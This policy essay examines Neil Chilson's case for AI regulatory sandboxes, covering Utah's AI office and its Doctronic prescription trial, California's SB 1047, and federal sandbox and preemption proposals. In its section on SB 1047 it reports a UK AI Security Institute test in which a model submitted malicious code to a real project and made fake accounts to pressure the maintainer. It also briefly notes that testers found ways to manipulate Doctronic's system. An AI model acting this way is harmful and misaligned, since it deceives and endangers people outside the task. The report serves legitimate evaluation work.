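# Neil Chilson's advocacy for AI regulatory sandboxes, from Utah's learning lab to federal proposals

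## Why Chilson wants AI tested in use before it is regulated

Neil Chilson is an American lawyer and computer scientist who argues that governments should learn from supervised use of artificial intelligence (AI) before writing new rules for it. The closest policy tool is the regulatory sandbox, which lets a company test a product for a limited time under a regulator's supervision, with some existing rules relaxed. Utah created a programme of this kind in its AI Policy Act of 2024. Chilson proposed a federal one in March 2025, and that September Senator Ted Cruz introduced the SANDBOX Act, a bill to create another.

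According to his biography at the Senate Rules Committee, Chilson left a telecommunications law firm for the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection and competition agency, where he advised the acting chair, Maureen Ohlhausen, and served as acting chief technologist. He later became a senior research fellow at Utah State University's Center for Growth and Opportunity. By March 2024 he was head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, a non-profit that promotes emerging technologies, though he tells Congress that the views in his testimony are his own and not necessarily the institute's.

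Most sandboxes follow the one that Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) announced in 2015. For example, a start-up can launch a new payment service on a small scale, with fewer rules and less risk of enforcement, while the FCA monitors it. *Regulatory Sandboxes* (2025), law professor Hilary Allen's review of the first decade of sandboxes, describes the model in roughly these terms.

Licensing requires developers to get government permission before building or releasing an AI system. Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer but it contains the answers* gives the early example of alehouses, which nobody in England could lawfully keep without a licence after 1552. A precautionary rule restricts a technology because of harms that people fear but have not yet observed. For example, a town might bar delivery robots from its pavements before one has hurt anyone. Licensing is often but not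 always precautionary. Parliament licensed alehouses because of "abuses and disorders" that it had already seen.

### From existing law to real use

Chilson and Sievert's op-ed *Utah is leading the way with AI. Regulators should take note* (2024) makes the argument most compactly. Stafford Palmieri Sievert is a venture investor and was then secretary of the Utah Republican Party. The two begin with ways AI is already used in Utah: picking out urgent cases for clinicians, checking payroll, planning lessons in a school district and mapping geology. They argue that existing law can deal with abuses of such tools, and that Utah's new Act generally ensures it does. In their view, legislators who feel pressed to act can do far more harm than good, because the technology is young and the issues are complex. Nobody can list all the harms in advance. Some appear only when people use a product, so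 a rule that deters use also limits the evidence available for writing a good one.

The argument depends mostly on the claim that studying AI without using it yields little evidence. Cautious regulators tend to assume that little is lost by studying a technology first and permitting it later. If the claim is right, delay means losing knowledge as well as benefits. Chilson and Sievert accept that AI will need "some measure of regulation" and that Utah's Act itself needs close watching. But they overstate the case when they describe unexpected harms as "otherwise impossible to anticipate", since developers and government evaluators find many failures before release. Learning from experience is sensible for payroll software, but it is a poor plan where a single failure could be very large or impossible to undo.

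Chilson had given a fuller account of existing law that March in his written testimony to a House subcommittee, *Government Overreach in the Presidential Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The testimony criticized President Biden's order on AI, which told developers of the largest models to report their training plans and test results to the government. Chilson said that the United States has no "Federal Computer Agency" and deals with harmful software through general laws on fraud, civil rights, unfair practices and unsafe products, through negligence and product-liability suits, and through the regulators of particular industries such as aviation. He argued that software has too many uses for any single agency to know enough to govern them all. He did not discuss licensing as such. In the hearing transcript, the House Committee on Oversight and Accountability's *White House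 Overreach on AI* (2024), he said that the bad things people do with AI are also bad when done with any other tool, so the law should target the harm.

Nicol Turner Lee of the Brookings Institution, who also testified that day, pointed to a weakness in this. People often do not know which factors an AI system used in a decision about their credit or housing, and a general law against discrimination does little for someone who cannot tell that someone has broken it. Wider use of AI will not solve this problem unless somebody collects the data, and Chilson was testifying against a federal requirement to report some of it, arguing in part that Congress had never authorised the requirement.

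The argument relies on existing law to catch abuses, but a sandbox relaxes existing law. Chilson (2025) also argued in House testimony the following April that existing regulation, and the threat of more, "hamper disruptive companies and penalize innovation". The two claims are compatible if general duties, such as the ban on fraud, stay in force and a regulator relaxes only the detailed rules for particular trades. Chilson and Sievert do not make that distinction in the op-ed, although their argument depends heavily on which laws a regulator would relax.

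Chilson has objected to AI licensing since May 2023, when Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told the Senate that the country needed a new agency to license AI work above a certain scale of capabilities (Wheeler 2023). Chilson responded with a satirical blog post, a "modest proposal" in the manner of Jonathan Swift, for an agency that would regulate all intelligence, including human intelligence. He explained on the Federalist Radio Hour, a podcast, that if that remit is absurdly wide, one covering all artificial intelligence is probably too wide as well. He argued that government should look at uses instead, with vehicle regulators handling self-driving cars.

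Licensing, he added, was "a pit of cronyism waiting to happen". The surest way to keep out competitors is to make it illegal to compete without a certificate, which large companies can afford. He thought this result likely but did not accuse Altman of wanting it. The argument is strongest against a licence that would cover small developers. A licence limited to the few companies able to train the largest models would shut out far fewer newcomers, though Chilson could fairly reply that such thresholds tend to change. He has kept to this position. When President Trump signed an order on the testing of advanced models in June 2026, *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing Prior to Frontier* quoted Chilson praising it for rejecting a "mandatory government licensing, preclearance, or permitting regime".

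### Utah's Act and California's SB 1047

Chilson and Sievert contrasted Utah's Act with SB 1047, a bill the California Senate had passed in May 2024 that covered the most powerful AI models. They wrote that the bill would make developers "get government permission before developing certain advanced tools" and would create a bureaucracy with the power to jail entrepreneurs who failed to meet vague reporting standards. They also wrote that "purely hypothetical concerns" had motivated it.

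The charge about permission was wrong. Under the text the Senate passed, developers did not need a license, and the new state office, the Frontier Model Division, had no power to approve or refuse a model. Before training a covered model, a developer had to judge for itself whether it could rule out certain hazardous capabilities. If it could not, it had to write a safety protocol, secure the model against theft, build in a means of shutting it down, and certify its compliance to the division every year. These were real burdens, and they began before training, which may be what Chilson and Sievert had in mind.

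The charge about jail rested on a narrow provision that would have required developers to sign their certificates under penalty of perjury. A person who knowingly lied to the state could in principle have gone to prison, but a developer who only failed to meet the standards would have faced a civil suit from the state attorney general. The division could not jail anyone, and amendments that August removed the division and the perjury clause.

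"Hypothetical" was the fairest of the three descriptions. The bill covered weapons capable of mass casualties, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure costing $500 million or more, and harms of similar size. No AI system had caused such harm by June 2024, so SB 1047 was precautionary. Chilson had been more careful on the podcast a year earlier, when he set "existential" harms aside but said people should think about them.

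Other critics objected to the bill's threshold, a complaint that fits Chilson's general case better. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), the bill would have covered models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and over $100 million to train. Critics expected this threshold to become outdated, eventually covering routine work while missing smaller models with dangerous abilities. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He thought it was too broad and not properly based on risk, according to *An Examination of California and New York Policy on Regulating Frontier AI* (2025), a paper by the industry association CCIA.

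CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that the frontier-AI laws California, New York and Illinois have since passed rely on transparency and incident reporting, and centre on published safety frameworks. California's law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It combines published risk assessments with incident reports and whistleblower protections, according to Center Forward (2026).

The word "hypothetical" is now harder to defend than the veto. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, ran an exercise in which Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and made fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute's report, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026), found that no harm resulted, but that the model attacked just as often in replays that described the target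 as a real, unrelated person. The institute had left internet access on and cyber safeguards off, so this was not ordinary use.

After that test, it is hard to call the behaviour hypothetical, although the catastrophes named in SB 1047 still are. The episode supports Chilson's view that contact with the real world exposes failures nobody planned for. It is also awkward for his argument, because an evaluator found this failure without a commercial launch or any relaxed rule, and the person most exposed to the risk had no part in the test.

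### A sandbox needs a rule to relax

Even if Chilson is right that rules should follow experience, a sandbox may be the wrong way to get that experience. Unlike licensing, which adds a rule, a sandbox relaxes an existing one. A company applies because a rule restricts what it wants to do, and it accepts supervision in exchange for relief. Without such a rule, the company has no reason to apply, and the regulator has no relief to offer in return for a look at the product. In June 2024 no American statute required a safety test before a company released a large general-purpose model, so the developers SB 1047 would have regulated had almost nothing to gain from a sandbox.

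Allen also argues that because firms volunteer for sandboxes, regulators learn nothing there about firms whose products already comply with the law or firms that claim the law does not apply to them. A developer of general-purpose models may well make that claim.

Neither the op-ed nor the 2024 testimony answers this objection, so the following reply is reconstructed from Chilson's premises. AI causes harm through particular uses. Many of the uses that could badly hurt someone, such as diagnosing a patient, driving a car or approving a loan, already fall under a regulator with detailed rules. Dangerous uses therefore usually have a rule that a sandbox could relax, and the sandbox would show the regulator how a general model behaves in practice in that field. Where no such rule exists, people are already using the product and gaining experience with it without a sandbox, and the courts can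 deal with injuries under general law.

That works well for a medical chatbot but badly for harms that fall outside any regulated trade. Computer-crime law forbids attacks like the one in the British test, but no regulator would relax that law for a trial, and no agency supervises the upkeep of other people's software projects. Someone also has to turn experience into evidence. The public knows about the episode because a government institute ran the test and published the result. In such cases, a duty to report incidents gives regulators information that a sandbox cannot, and it would also create a rule that a future sandbox could relax.

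### What earlier sandboxes taught regulators

Chilson's argument depends on regulators learning from supervised use, which can now be checked against a decade of experience, mostly in finance. When the FCA assessed its own programme in 2017, it credited the sandbox with getting products to market faster, easing access to finance, getting more products tested, and building consumer safeguards into new services. Allen observes that only the safeguards directly address the public's needs.

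In the most prominent independent study, Giulio Cornelli and fellow economists at the Bank for International Settlements tracked the funding, survival and patenting of firms in the British sandbox, which admitted companies in successive groups. They reported in a 2020 working paper that firms raised about 15 per cent more capital after entry, relative to firms that did not enter. Admission may have reduced investors' uncertainty about regulation. The economists did not rule out that it also worked as a stamp of approval, which would put firms outside the sandbox at a disadvantage. They added that helping young firms raise money is only one of a sandbox's several aims, and that the result does not prove that sandboxes benefit society overall.

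None of this measures what regulators learned. Doug Sarro's work on Canadian sandboxes for cryptocurrency trading platforms, which Allen discusses, comes closest to testing Chilson's claim, and its findings are discouraging. Regulators tended to act on a risk only when it resembled one they knew from traditional securities, or after consumers had suffered enough harm to draw public attention. Supervised use did not lead them to anticipate unfamiliar harms, which are the ones Chilson most wants it to reveal. However, crypto platforms are not AI products, and a better-staffed regulator might do better.

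Staffing a sandbox is also difficult. A 2019 report by a UN special advocate on inclusive finance and a Cambridge research centre found that almost two thirds of the regulators interviewed had significantly underestimated the resources a sandbox takes. It also concluded that regulators could answer most of the questions raised by sandbox tests without a live test. Trials that involve several regulators are harder still. When an international network of financial regulators invited firms to test products across borders in 2020, 38 applied, nine passed the assessment and two reached live testing.

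Allen concludes from this record that regulators can learn without loosening rules. They can talk to start-ups informally or through an advice office, and so avoid becoming a "cheerleader" for firms they have chosen to nurture. A regulator that becomes one may adopt the industry's view of its own product and be slow to share bad news with other agencies. Allen's doubts about whether generative AI is useful at all have dated quickly, since they rest partly on examples such as a model that miscounted the letters in "strawberry", but the points about learning do not depend on them. Still, a company tells an advice office what it expects its product to do, and Chilson could reply that only a trial shows what customers do with it.

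What a regulator can learn from a sandbox is also limited by who enters it. Legal Theory Blog's *Ganesh, Guridi & Moraes on AI Regulatory Sandboxes* (2026) presents a paper in which Bhargavi Ganesh, Jose Guridi and Thiago Moraes compared 16 AI-relevant sandboxes in 13 jurisdictions, using official documents on their goals, entry criteria and participants. All 16 programmes list regulatory learning as an aim, and 13 include benefit to society in their entry criteria. Businesses form the largest group in every programme that has published its participants, even where other organisations may apply. No programme explicitly admits individuals or informal groups. Ganesh and colleagues studied stated aims and admissions, so they could not determine how much any regulator had learned. Chilson and Sievert wanted data on how the public uses AI, but regulators who admit mostly companies will see that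 use mainly through the companies' products.

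## Utah's AI office and its agreements with companies

Utah's AI Policy Act (SB 149), which Chilson and Sievert praised, adds some duties for companies that use AI and lets the state relax others. Governor Spencer Cox signed it on 13 March 2024, according to AI CERTs' *Utah AI Transparency mandates reshape governance*, and it took effect on 1 May. A later law, SB 332, postponed the act's expiry to 1 July 2027, according to Recording Law's *Utah AI Laws and Regulation (2026)*.

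The new duties mostly require companies to be honest with customers. People in licensed occupations, such as doctors and therapists, must disclose when a client is dealing with AI. Consumer protection law also applies to what a company does through AI, so a shop cannot avoid liability by blaming a chatbot that invented a refund policy. In 2025 SB 226 extended disclosure to consumer transactions and confirmed this liability, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*. *Utah Approves AI for Prescription Refill Process*, by the law firm Polsinelli, notes that the amendments put more weight on "high-risk" interactions, including those that involve health data. Chilson relies on general duties like these to catch abuses.

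The Act also created Utah's AI office, which some press reports wrongly date to 2023. The office signs mitigation agreements and runs the learning lab, which studies AI uses, judges whether current or proposed rules work, and recommends legislation. The office's director, Zach Boyd, a mathematician at Brigham Young University, said in late 2024 that the lab would typically spend two to four months on a subject. He told Pluribus News in *Zach Boyd, director of Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* that an office that took a year and a half would find that the industry had moved on.

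The Utah Legislature's *Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy Amendments* (2026) revised the scheme and took effect on 6 May 2026. The office can now sign a "joint interpretation agreement", which clarifies how a law applies to a product, and it can extend an agreement twice instead of once. The amendments also removed two provisions that tied the agreements to learning. The office no longer has to consider how useful an applicant's technology would be to the lab's research, or work with participants to set benchmarks and assess outcomes. It still negotiates benchmarks in practice, and it must still audit participants and report its findings to legislators every year.

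### From application to expiry

Anyone may apply if they have or want customers in Utah, use AI in their business and would benefit from relief from a state rule. Under the Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Policy Act* (2024), as amended, an applicant must show that it has the expertise and money to run the trial, that it has a plan to monitor and limit the risks, and that the trial is small enough for those risks. It must also show that the product offers substantial consumer benefits that "may outweigh" the risks of relaxed enforcement. This modest standard is sensible because a company that could already prove the benefits would have little need for a trial.

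The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Regulatory Relief Process* sets out eight steps for health products. After an informal conversation, the company submits a proposal of two to ten pages and discusses it with the office. It then writes a longer proposal, typically 20 to 50 pages, which the office and outside reviewers with clinical and technical experience read. A second meeting covers the reviewers' findings. Next, the company hands over its privacy policy, customer terms and insurance policy, along with a working version of the product for officials to try to break. The company and the office then negotiate the terms and sign the agreement, which the head of the agency that regulates the field must also sign.

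The state can cap the company's fines, give it time, such as 30 days, to correct a breach before any penalty, protect it from enforcement while it follows agreed standards, or waive a specific rule. It can relax only state rules, and every rule the agreement does not name still applies. Customers who are harmed can still sue.

In return, the company sends the office monthly data on performance and adverse events, and meets officials to discuss them. The office also expects a public report each quarter showing how often human reviewers disagree with the AI and how often they disagree with each other. By the end of the eleventh month, the company reports on safety, benefits and lessons learned, and may ask for an extension or a change in the law.

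An agreement lasts up to 12 months and can be extended twice, for a maximum of three years. The office may end it at any time and for any reason. When it ends, the old rule applies again in full, even if the trial went well, unless the Legislature or the responsible agency has changed that rule. Boyd told Pluribus News that the relief is meant to run out, with the office telling legislators what a permanent solution would look like.

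### Doctronic's prescription renewals

Doctronic runs an AI system that asks people about their health. The company wanted the system to renew prescriptions, a decision that only licensed clinicians may make in Utah. Doctronic and the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy signed the *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) in October 2025, although it is titled a draft. In the agreement, the state's Division of Professional Licensing promises not to enforce its rules on unlicensed practice, and some of its telehealth rules, against renewals that follow the agreed procedure. The service started that December, according to Deseret News (2026).

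Doctronic argued that all but five of Utah's counties are short of primary care doctors in at least some areas, and that routine prescription renewals take up the time of the doctors they have. It offered a study that compared its system with clinicians in 500 urgent-care cases. The system's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81 per cent of cases, and its treatment plan matched in 99.2 per cent. The company's two founders helped write the study, which tested the diagnosis of urgent complaints, not the renewal of long-term medicines.

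To renew a prescription, a patient first proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The system checks the details against Surescripts, a prescription database, then asks about the condition, side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent tests. If the answers fit clinical guidelines, it authorises a supply of 30, 60 or 90 days. Otherwise, it passes the case to a physician. The patient or pharmacist can also ask for a physician at any point. The system is not allowed to start a new medicine, change a dose or renew a controlled substance, but the original list of 192 medicines included blood thinners and antidepressants as well as vitamins.

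Physician review was to loosen in three phases. For the first 250 patients, a Utah-licensed physician would check each renewal before it reached the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, physicians would check each renewal after it reached the pharmacy, and from then on they would check 5 to 10 per cent each month. The office has since tightened the first phase by requiring 250 filled prescriptions in each group of medicines before it will consider moving that group to the second phase. It also removed butalbital, used for headaches, and flecainide, used for irregular heartbeat, from the list.

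In May 2026 the state published results from the first five months, all from the first phase. The system recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91 per cent of those recommendations, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. When the first physician asked for more information, a second reviewed the case. At least one of the two supported renewal 97 per cent of the time. The system withheld renewal in the other 28 per cent of cases. Physicians called 31 per cent of its decisions to withhold on clinical grounds overly cautious.

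The 91 per cent figure is the better guide because the second physician saw only cases that the first had not approved, so a second opinion could raise the system's score but never lower it. The sample was also small, and Doctronic's own physicians reviewed the cases. State of Utah slides for the medical board report that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as with each other, which is reassuring about the remaining 9 per cent. But agreement doesn't establish that patients had good outcomes, since physicians who read the same AI-gathered history can all miss what the system failed to ask.

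After about three months, the office reported that it had heard of no serious safety incidents. Its status update, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, adds that no disagreement between the system and a physician carried more than a minor-to-moderate risk. The office had only anecdotal evidence of benefits, such as praise for round-the-clock service and help in several languages. It had agreed with Doctronic to collect safety data first and leave most measures of benefit to later phases.

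Outside security testers found ways a hostile user might manipulate the system. The office replied in the same update that safeguards make harm to typical users unlikely and that hard stops prevent the system from dispensing controlled substances. The hard stops address the most obvious motive for an attack, but the reply offers less assurance about someone who wants an unsuitable drug that is not controlled, because that person is not a typical user.

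In April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the immediate suspension of Doctronic's trial. It warned that patients who keep renewing prescriptions without an assessment may stay on outdated or inferior treatment "for months or years". The board also complained that the state had not consulted it. Doctronic's proposal had presented the trial as a chance for the board to learn, but the board heard about it only after the system was live.

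The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) answered that the agreement was "a controlled test", that a physician was reviewing every refill, and that the state had no financial interest in the company. The point about review was correct but answered the objection only for the first phase. The agreement's limit on how many times a patient can renew before seeing a clinician is a better answer. The programme continued, and the office set up a joint working group with the board. It also began an independent review of Doctronic's data and had the company clarify its liability in its terms. Doctors were still wary in July, when KUER carried an Associated Press report on the scheme, *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). According to the report, federal law does not allow AI to handle prescriptions either, but the Food and Drug Administration had signalled it did not plan to intervene.

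Responsibility for prescription renewals is less clear than the office suggests. The office tells patients that a licensed physician's name is on every renewal and that the licensing standards for such professionals are "untouched". But the licensing division promises, in the agreement it signed, not to discipline a physician merely for being the named prescriber of a renewal that the AI authorised. Patients can still sue the physician, but the regulator has given up one of its usual ways of holding the physician to account.

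### Six more agreements and a chatbot law

The office signed its first agreement on 2 December 2024 with ElizaChat, a Utah company whose app offers teenagers guided conversations about their emotions and relationships. Schools provide the app, and the agreement allows a phased rollout in participating districts. A conversation might drift into therapy, which requires a licence. If that happens by accident, ElizaChat has 30 days to correct it, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence regulatory mitigation agreement with ElizaChat*. The company must also have a procedure for referring severe cases to trusted adults. This concession is much narrower than Doctronic's because it covers only accidental violations and does not permit the app to practise therapy.

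Dentacor, which helps to diagnose dental conditions, followed in May 2025. Since the Doctronic agreement, the office has authorised Legion Health to renew psychiatric medicines and August AI to run a similar renewal service. In October 2026 the state announced trials with Nolla Health in acne care and Expect Fitness in postpartum physical therapy, as Stevens (2026) reported in *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*. The office has made seven known agreements in about two years. It publicly lists agreements but not applications, and the Doctronic contract classes the company's application as a protected record, so outsiders cannot easily tell how many companies applied or how many the office turned away.

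All seven products concern health, although the programme is open to every regulated field. The office says this is because health care has many rules and AI has outgrown them faster there than in other fields. The payroll checks and lesson plans that Chilson and Sievert described probably needed no regulatory relief, so the office has not encountered them through its agreements.

The learning lab's clearest effect on the law is HB 452, a 2025 statute on mental health chatbots that passed unanimously. A chatbot must disclose that it is not human before a user first gains access, again if the user returns after more than seven days, and whenever the user asks. Its supplier may not sell users' identifiable health information or what they type, with some exceptions, according to Mondaq's *Utah Enacts AI Amendments Targeted at Mental Health Chatbots and Generative AI*. Governor Cox and Margaret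 Busse, who heads the Department of Commerce, wrote in *Utah Has Found the Right Middle Ground on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that the bill grew out of the lab's first report, which also recommended legal protection for developers who follow best practices.

The lab gathered its evidence for HB 452 through ordinary study, consulting hundreds of people in mental health and AI. By late 2024 it had finished and was proposing legislation. ElizaChat signed its agreement that December, too late for the state to have learned much from its app. The same study produced a guidance letter for therapists, an area where Boyd saw no need for new legislation. The office says it has also supported laws on deepfakes and social media data, but none of the laws it lists changes the prescribing rules it relaxed for Doctronic. So far, Utah's record fits Hilary Allen's view, that regulators can learn without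 loosening rules, at least as well as it fits Chilson's.

### What the trials have taught the state

Boyd told Pluribus News that mitigation agreements let the state make "data driven decisions based on actual outcomes", which is almost the same claim Chilson makes. Doctronic is the best test of this claim because it has published the most, but its results come from a phase in which a physician still authorised every renewal. An AI system can prepare a case for a physician without replacing one, so the state might have collected much of the same evidence with the licensing rule in place. The regulatory relief probably did matter to physicians who approved renewals without speaking to the patient. Evidence of the unexpected harms that concern Chilson will come mainly from the later phases.

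The trial also has no comparison group in the usual sense. The Department of Commerce calls it a "controlled test", but it is controlled only in the sense that it is supervised. The agreement's benchmarks cover how often physicians agree with the system, how often patients and pharmacists ask for a physician, how quickly renewals go through and how satisfied customers are. None of them compares Doctronic's patients with similar patients who renew through a clinic, so the state could learn that the service is quick and popular but not whether fewer people run out of medicine or come to harm.

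Utah has improved its supervision in the newer treatment trials, though the medical board's complaint seems to have prompted at least some of the tighter oversight. In the first phase, two independent Utah-licensed physicians must approve every prescription. A company may apply to move on only after hundreds of cases with at least 95 per cent agreement and no failure to stop when the rules required it. Doctronic would miss that threshold on its 91 per cent figure but meet it on its 97 per cent figure, so the choice of measure matters. Companies must report a severe adverse event to regulators within 24 hours, and the system then returns to full physician review. Outside firms and academic groups will also check decision logs.

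Better measurement may matter more than further regulatory relief. Hughes (2026) reports in *CHAI's CEO on how state AI sandboxes could fill the evidence gap* that Brian Anderson, who leads the Coalition for Health AI, argues that the industry's main obstacle is a lack of proof that its tools work, not policy. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Learning from Utah's AI Regulatory Sandbox* (2026), though sympathetic, warns that waivers for individual companies invite favouritism and take a lot of paperwork. It suggests that the state eventually grant waivers to any company that meets a performance benchmark. That would be fairer to competitors, but Utah would need to know which benchmarks predict good outcomes for patients.

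### Copies in other states

Other states have pursued similar programmes without waiting for these results. By late 2024, when Utah was just beginning to sign agreements, its approach had inspired a model bill from the American Legislative Exchange Council, a conservative group that drafts model state laws. Texas has since created a programme that lets companies test AI systems with limited access to the market and without the usual licences. Applicants need approval from the state's Department of Information Resources and any other agency concerned, and must describe the system's intended use and assess its benefits, according to Manatt's *Testing the Future of AI*. The law firm Hooper Lundy also lists Arizona and Delaware among the states with sandbox frameworks, and Wyoming was preparing one in January 2026. Like Utah's, these programmes can waive only state rules, so a company held back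 by a federal rule would need relief from the federal government.

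## Chilson's 2025 plan for a federal sandbox

On 14 March 2025, Chilson proposed a way to give companies that federal relief, responding to the White House's request for public ideas for its planned AI Action Plan. In *Comment on Request for Information*, Chilson and Smith (2025) suggested one sandbox spanning many federal agencies to speed up AI in federally regulated industries. Josh Smith leads energy policy at the Abundance Institute, and the two gave the views as their own, not the institute's. In a footnote, they wrote that the sandbox "would serve a purpose similar to the regulatory mitigation program" run by Utah's learning lab.

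The sandbox would have five jobs, illustrated here by a hypothetical company that wants to use AI-piloted drones to deliver prescription medicines. The company has to separately approach aviation officials, who control the flight, and drug officials, who control the cargo.

The sandbox's staff would coordinate the agencies by settling which ones take part and giving them a common procedure and a standard form of agreement. They would set the entry criteria and the rules for leaving, admit and monitor participants, and keep shared resources, mainly a library of template agreements. They would also match the drone company with the right agencies and help the two sides negotiate a time-limited agreement on which rules to relax. Finally, they would use what they had learned to recommend legal changes to agencies and Congress. Chilson and Smith acknowledged that these changes could fill "gaps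 in legal protections" as well as remove obstacles.

Utah's AI office already does most of this on a smaller scale. Coordinating agencies is the harder part. Utah needed only one licensing division to agree to Doctronic's trial, but the drone company would need several federal agencies to agree at once. Financial regulators tried joint testing across borders, with little success.

### An advocate that also supervises

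Chilson and Smith wanted the staff to act as a "pro-innovation advocate" to the agencies while companies negotiate their agreements. There is a reasonable case for this, because agencies tend to be cautious. Officials will probably be blamed for approving a harmful product but rarely hear complaints about delaying a useful one. An advocate inside government could correct for that caution, and the agency could still argue the other side.

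But the same staff would monitor the company during the trial. After pressing a reluctant agency to accept the drones, they would have to report any safety failures, such as drones dropping parcels on people. They would also write the recommendations to Congress, so any reluctance to admit a bad result would carry over into the law. Hilary Allen's worry about regulators who become cheerleaders applies more strongly here, since advocacy would be part of the job. Chilson and Smith could have avoided most of the problem by leaving the monitoring to the agencies, or to outside reviewers of the kind Utah now uses.

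Chilson's 2025 plan also suggested that access to some federal data sets could depend on taking part in the sandbox. This would give companies a reason to apply even if they did not need relief from any rule. A developer of general-purpose models, for example, might well accept supervision in return for good training data.

The condition fits poorly with the rest of their comment. Chilson and Smith also urged the government to open up its unstructured data, such as text, images and audio, and to stop federal websites from blocking automated collection. They said that much of this data carries few legal constraints and no privacy or security risk. If so, there is no safety reason to withhold it from companies outside the sandbox. The condition would make more sense for sensitive records, where monitoring protects the people they describe, but Chilson and Smith did not say which data sets they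 had in mind.

### What the plan leaves open

Chilson and Smith did not name a body to run the sandbox. They proposed it in a chapter on giving the White House control of AI policy, so they probably expected the White House to run it or choose who would. They also did not say what happens when an agency refuses. In Utah, the head of the responsible agency must sign the agreement and so can effectively veto it. The federal agreements would also be between companies and regulators, which suggests that an agency could decline. An advocate without the power to overrule a hostile agency may get little from it, but using that power would mean setting aside the judgement of the officials who know the field.

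The legal basis is also unclear. An agency can often relax its own rules, but it generally cannot waive a requirement that Congress put in a statute. Chilson and Smith addressed their plan to the executive branch and did not distinguish between agency rules and statutory requirements. They also gave no maximum length for an agreement, no test of consumer benefit and no duty to publish results. A short response to a public consultation could hardly settle all of this, but whether the public learns anything from a trial depends on these details.

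### A small part of a larger programme

The sandbox takes up about a page of the plan. Chilson and Smith opened with state AI laws, which they wanted Congress to preempt. They counted more than 700 AI bills in state legislatures by the end of February 2025 and called the result a "patchwork of conflicting overregulation". Until Congress acted, they wanted agencies to advise on when a state's AI rules would cost it federal funds, and the Justice Department to support private lawsuits against state laws that burden interstate commerce.

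They also proposed limiting the liability of developers of general-purpose models for damage that other people cause with them. They argued that developers cannot foresee every use, and that the threat of lawsuits would push them to restrict their models and would hurt small and open-source developers most. The proposal makes sense when a fraudster misuses a model, but it weakens the lawsuits that Chilson relies on elsewhere as an alternative to new AI rules. A victim who could sue only an anonymous or bankrupt user would get little from the courts.

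A safe harbour would exempt developers of general-purpose models from other state and federal regulatory requirements if they followed a set of "light-touch" practices. Chilson and Smith attached no time limit or monitoring to this exemption. It would therefore give the largest developers more relief than a sandbox could, without requiring any evidence in return, so they would have little reason to enter one.

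Chilson and Smith wanted the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, which reviews regulations for the White House, to write a cost-benefit test for proposed federal AI rules. Officials would ask how a rule would affect productivity and competition, which useful products it might delay, whether it would significantly reduce "empirical and significant risks", and whether it allowed for sandboxes. The word "empirical" would make precautionary rules hard to justify. Chilson and Smith did not ask for the same test before an agency relaxes a rule, although a badly chosen waiver can also do harm.

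Within three weeks, on 1 April, Chilson took parts of this programme to a House subcommittee. He called Utah's Act a thoughtful approach and cited the state's agreement with ElizaChat. *America's AI Moonshot* (House Oversight Committee, 2025), the hearing transcript, records him asking Congress to defend AI companies from conflicting state rules while "creating Federal regulatory sandboxes for cooperative experimentation".

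The next day, in *The Vibrant AI Competitive Landscape*, Chilson (2025) proposed six measures to a different House subcommittee, listing preemption first. The others were limits on developers' liability for misuse by third parties, a safe harbour, a legal right to own and use computing power, a clearer division of liability between developers and the companies that deploy their models, and the release of federal data. He drew the list from the March comment but left out the sandbox. He had asked for one a day earlier, so he had clearly not dropped the idea. The second hearing was about competition, but a standard argument for sandboxes is that they help newcomers past rules that favour established companies, so the omission suggests that preemption mattered more to him.

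### The Action Plan and the 2026 framework

The administration published its AI Action Plan in July 2025. The plan, reproduced in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), recommends "regulatory sandboxes or AI Centers of Excellence around the country" where researchers, start-ups and established companies can quickly test AI tools. Agencies such as the Food and Drug Administration and the Securities and Exchange Commission would enable them, with help from the Commerce Department's work on AI evaluation.

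The administration's plan only loosely resembled Chilson and Smith's proposal. It described several sites rather than a single interagency body, and it did not mention mitigation agreements or an advocate. It was also stricter about openness, requiring participants to commit to sharing their data and results. Like Chilson and Smith, the administration wanted to steer federal money away from states with burdensome AI rules, though it added that Washington should not interfere with "prudent" state laws. These similarities do not show that Chilson influenced the plan. He and Smith were answering a public request, and sandboxes were already a familiar idea.

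The plan had the same legal gap as their proposal. In *Advancing America's AI Action Plan*, a letter to a congressional committee, the National Taxpayers Union argued that the sandboxes depended heavily on coordination within the executive branch and needed a lasting basis in statute.

In March 2026 the White House turned to Congress with its *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a four-page list of requests for legislation. One sentence calls for sandboxes "for AI applications", without specifying who would run them or which rules they could relax. The White House also opposed creating a federal body to write AI rules, preferring existing regulators with expertise in their fields. Both points fit Chilson's view that government should regulate uses of AI rather than the models.

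The White House gave far more space to preemption. It asked Congress to override state AI laws that impose "undue burdens", and in particular to stop states from regulating AI development or penalising developers for what third parties do with their models. States would keep their general laws, including those that protect children and consumers, their zoning powers, and control over their own use of AI.

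### Praising one state and overriding the others

Utah could run its experiment because American states may write different laws, so it is odd to hold Utah up as a model while asking Congress to stop other states from trying something else. Chilson's answer is in *Four Pages That Could Reshape American AI Policy*, his April 2026 defence of the framework, although it does not mention Utah or sandboxes. He argued that developing a model is "inherently interstate", because a company trains it in one state and deploys it in all of them. If several states set different duties for developers, the strictest could end up governing the whole country without the rest having voted for it. He denied that preemption would give companies immunity, since states could still enforce their general laws.

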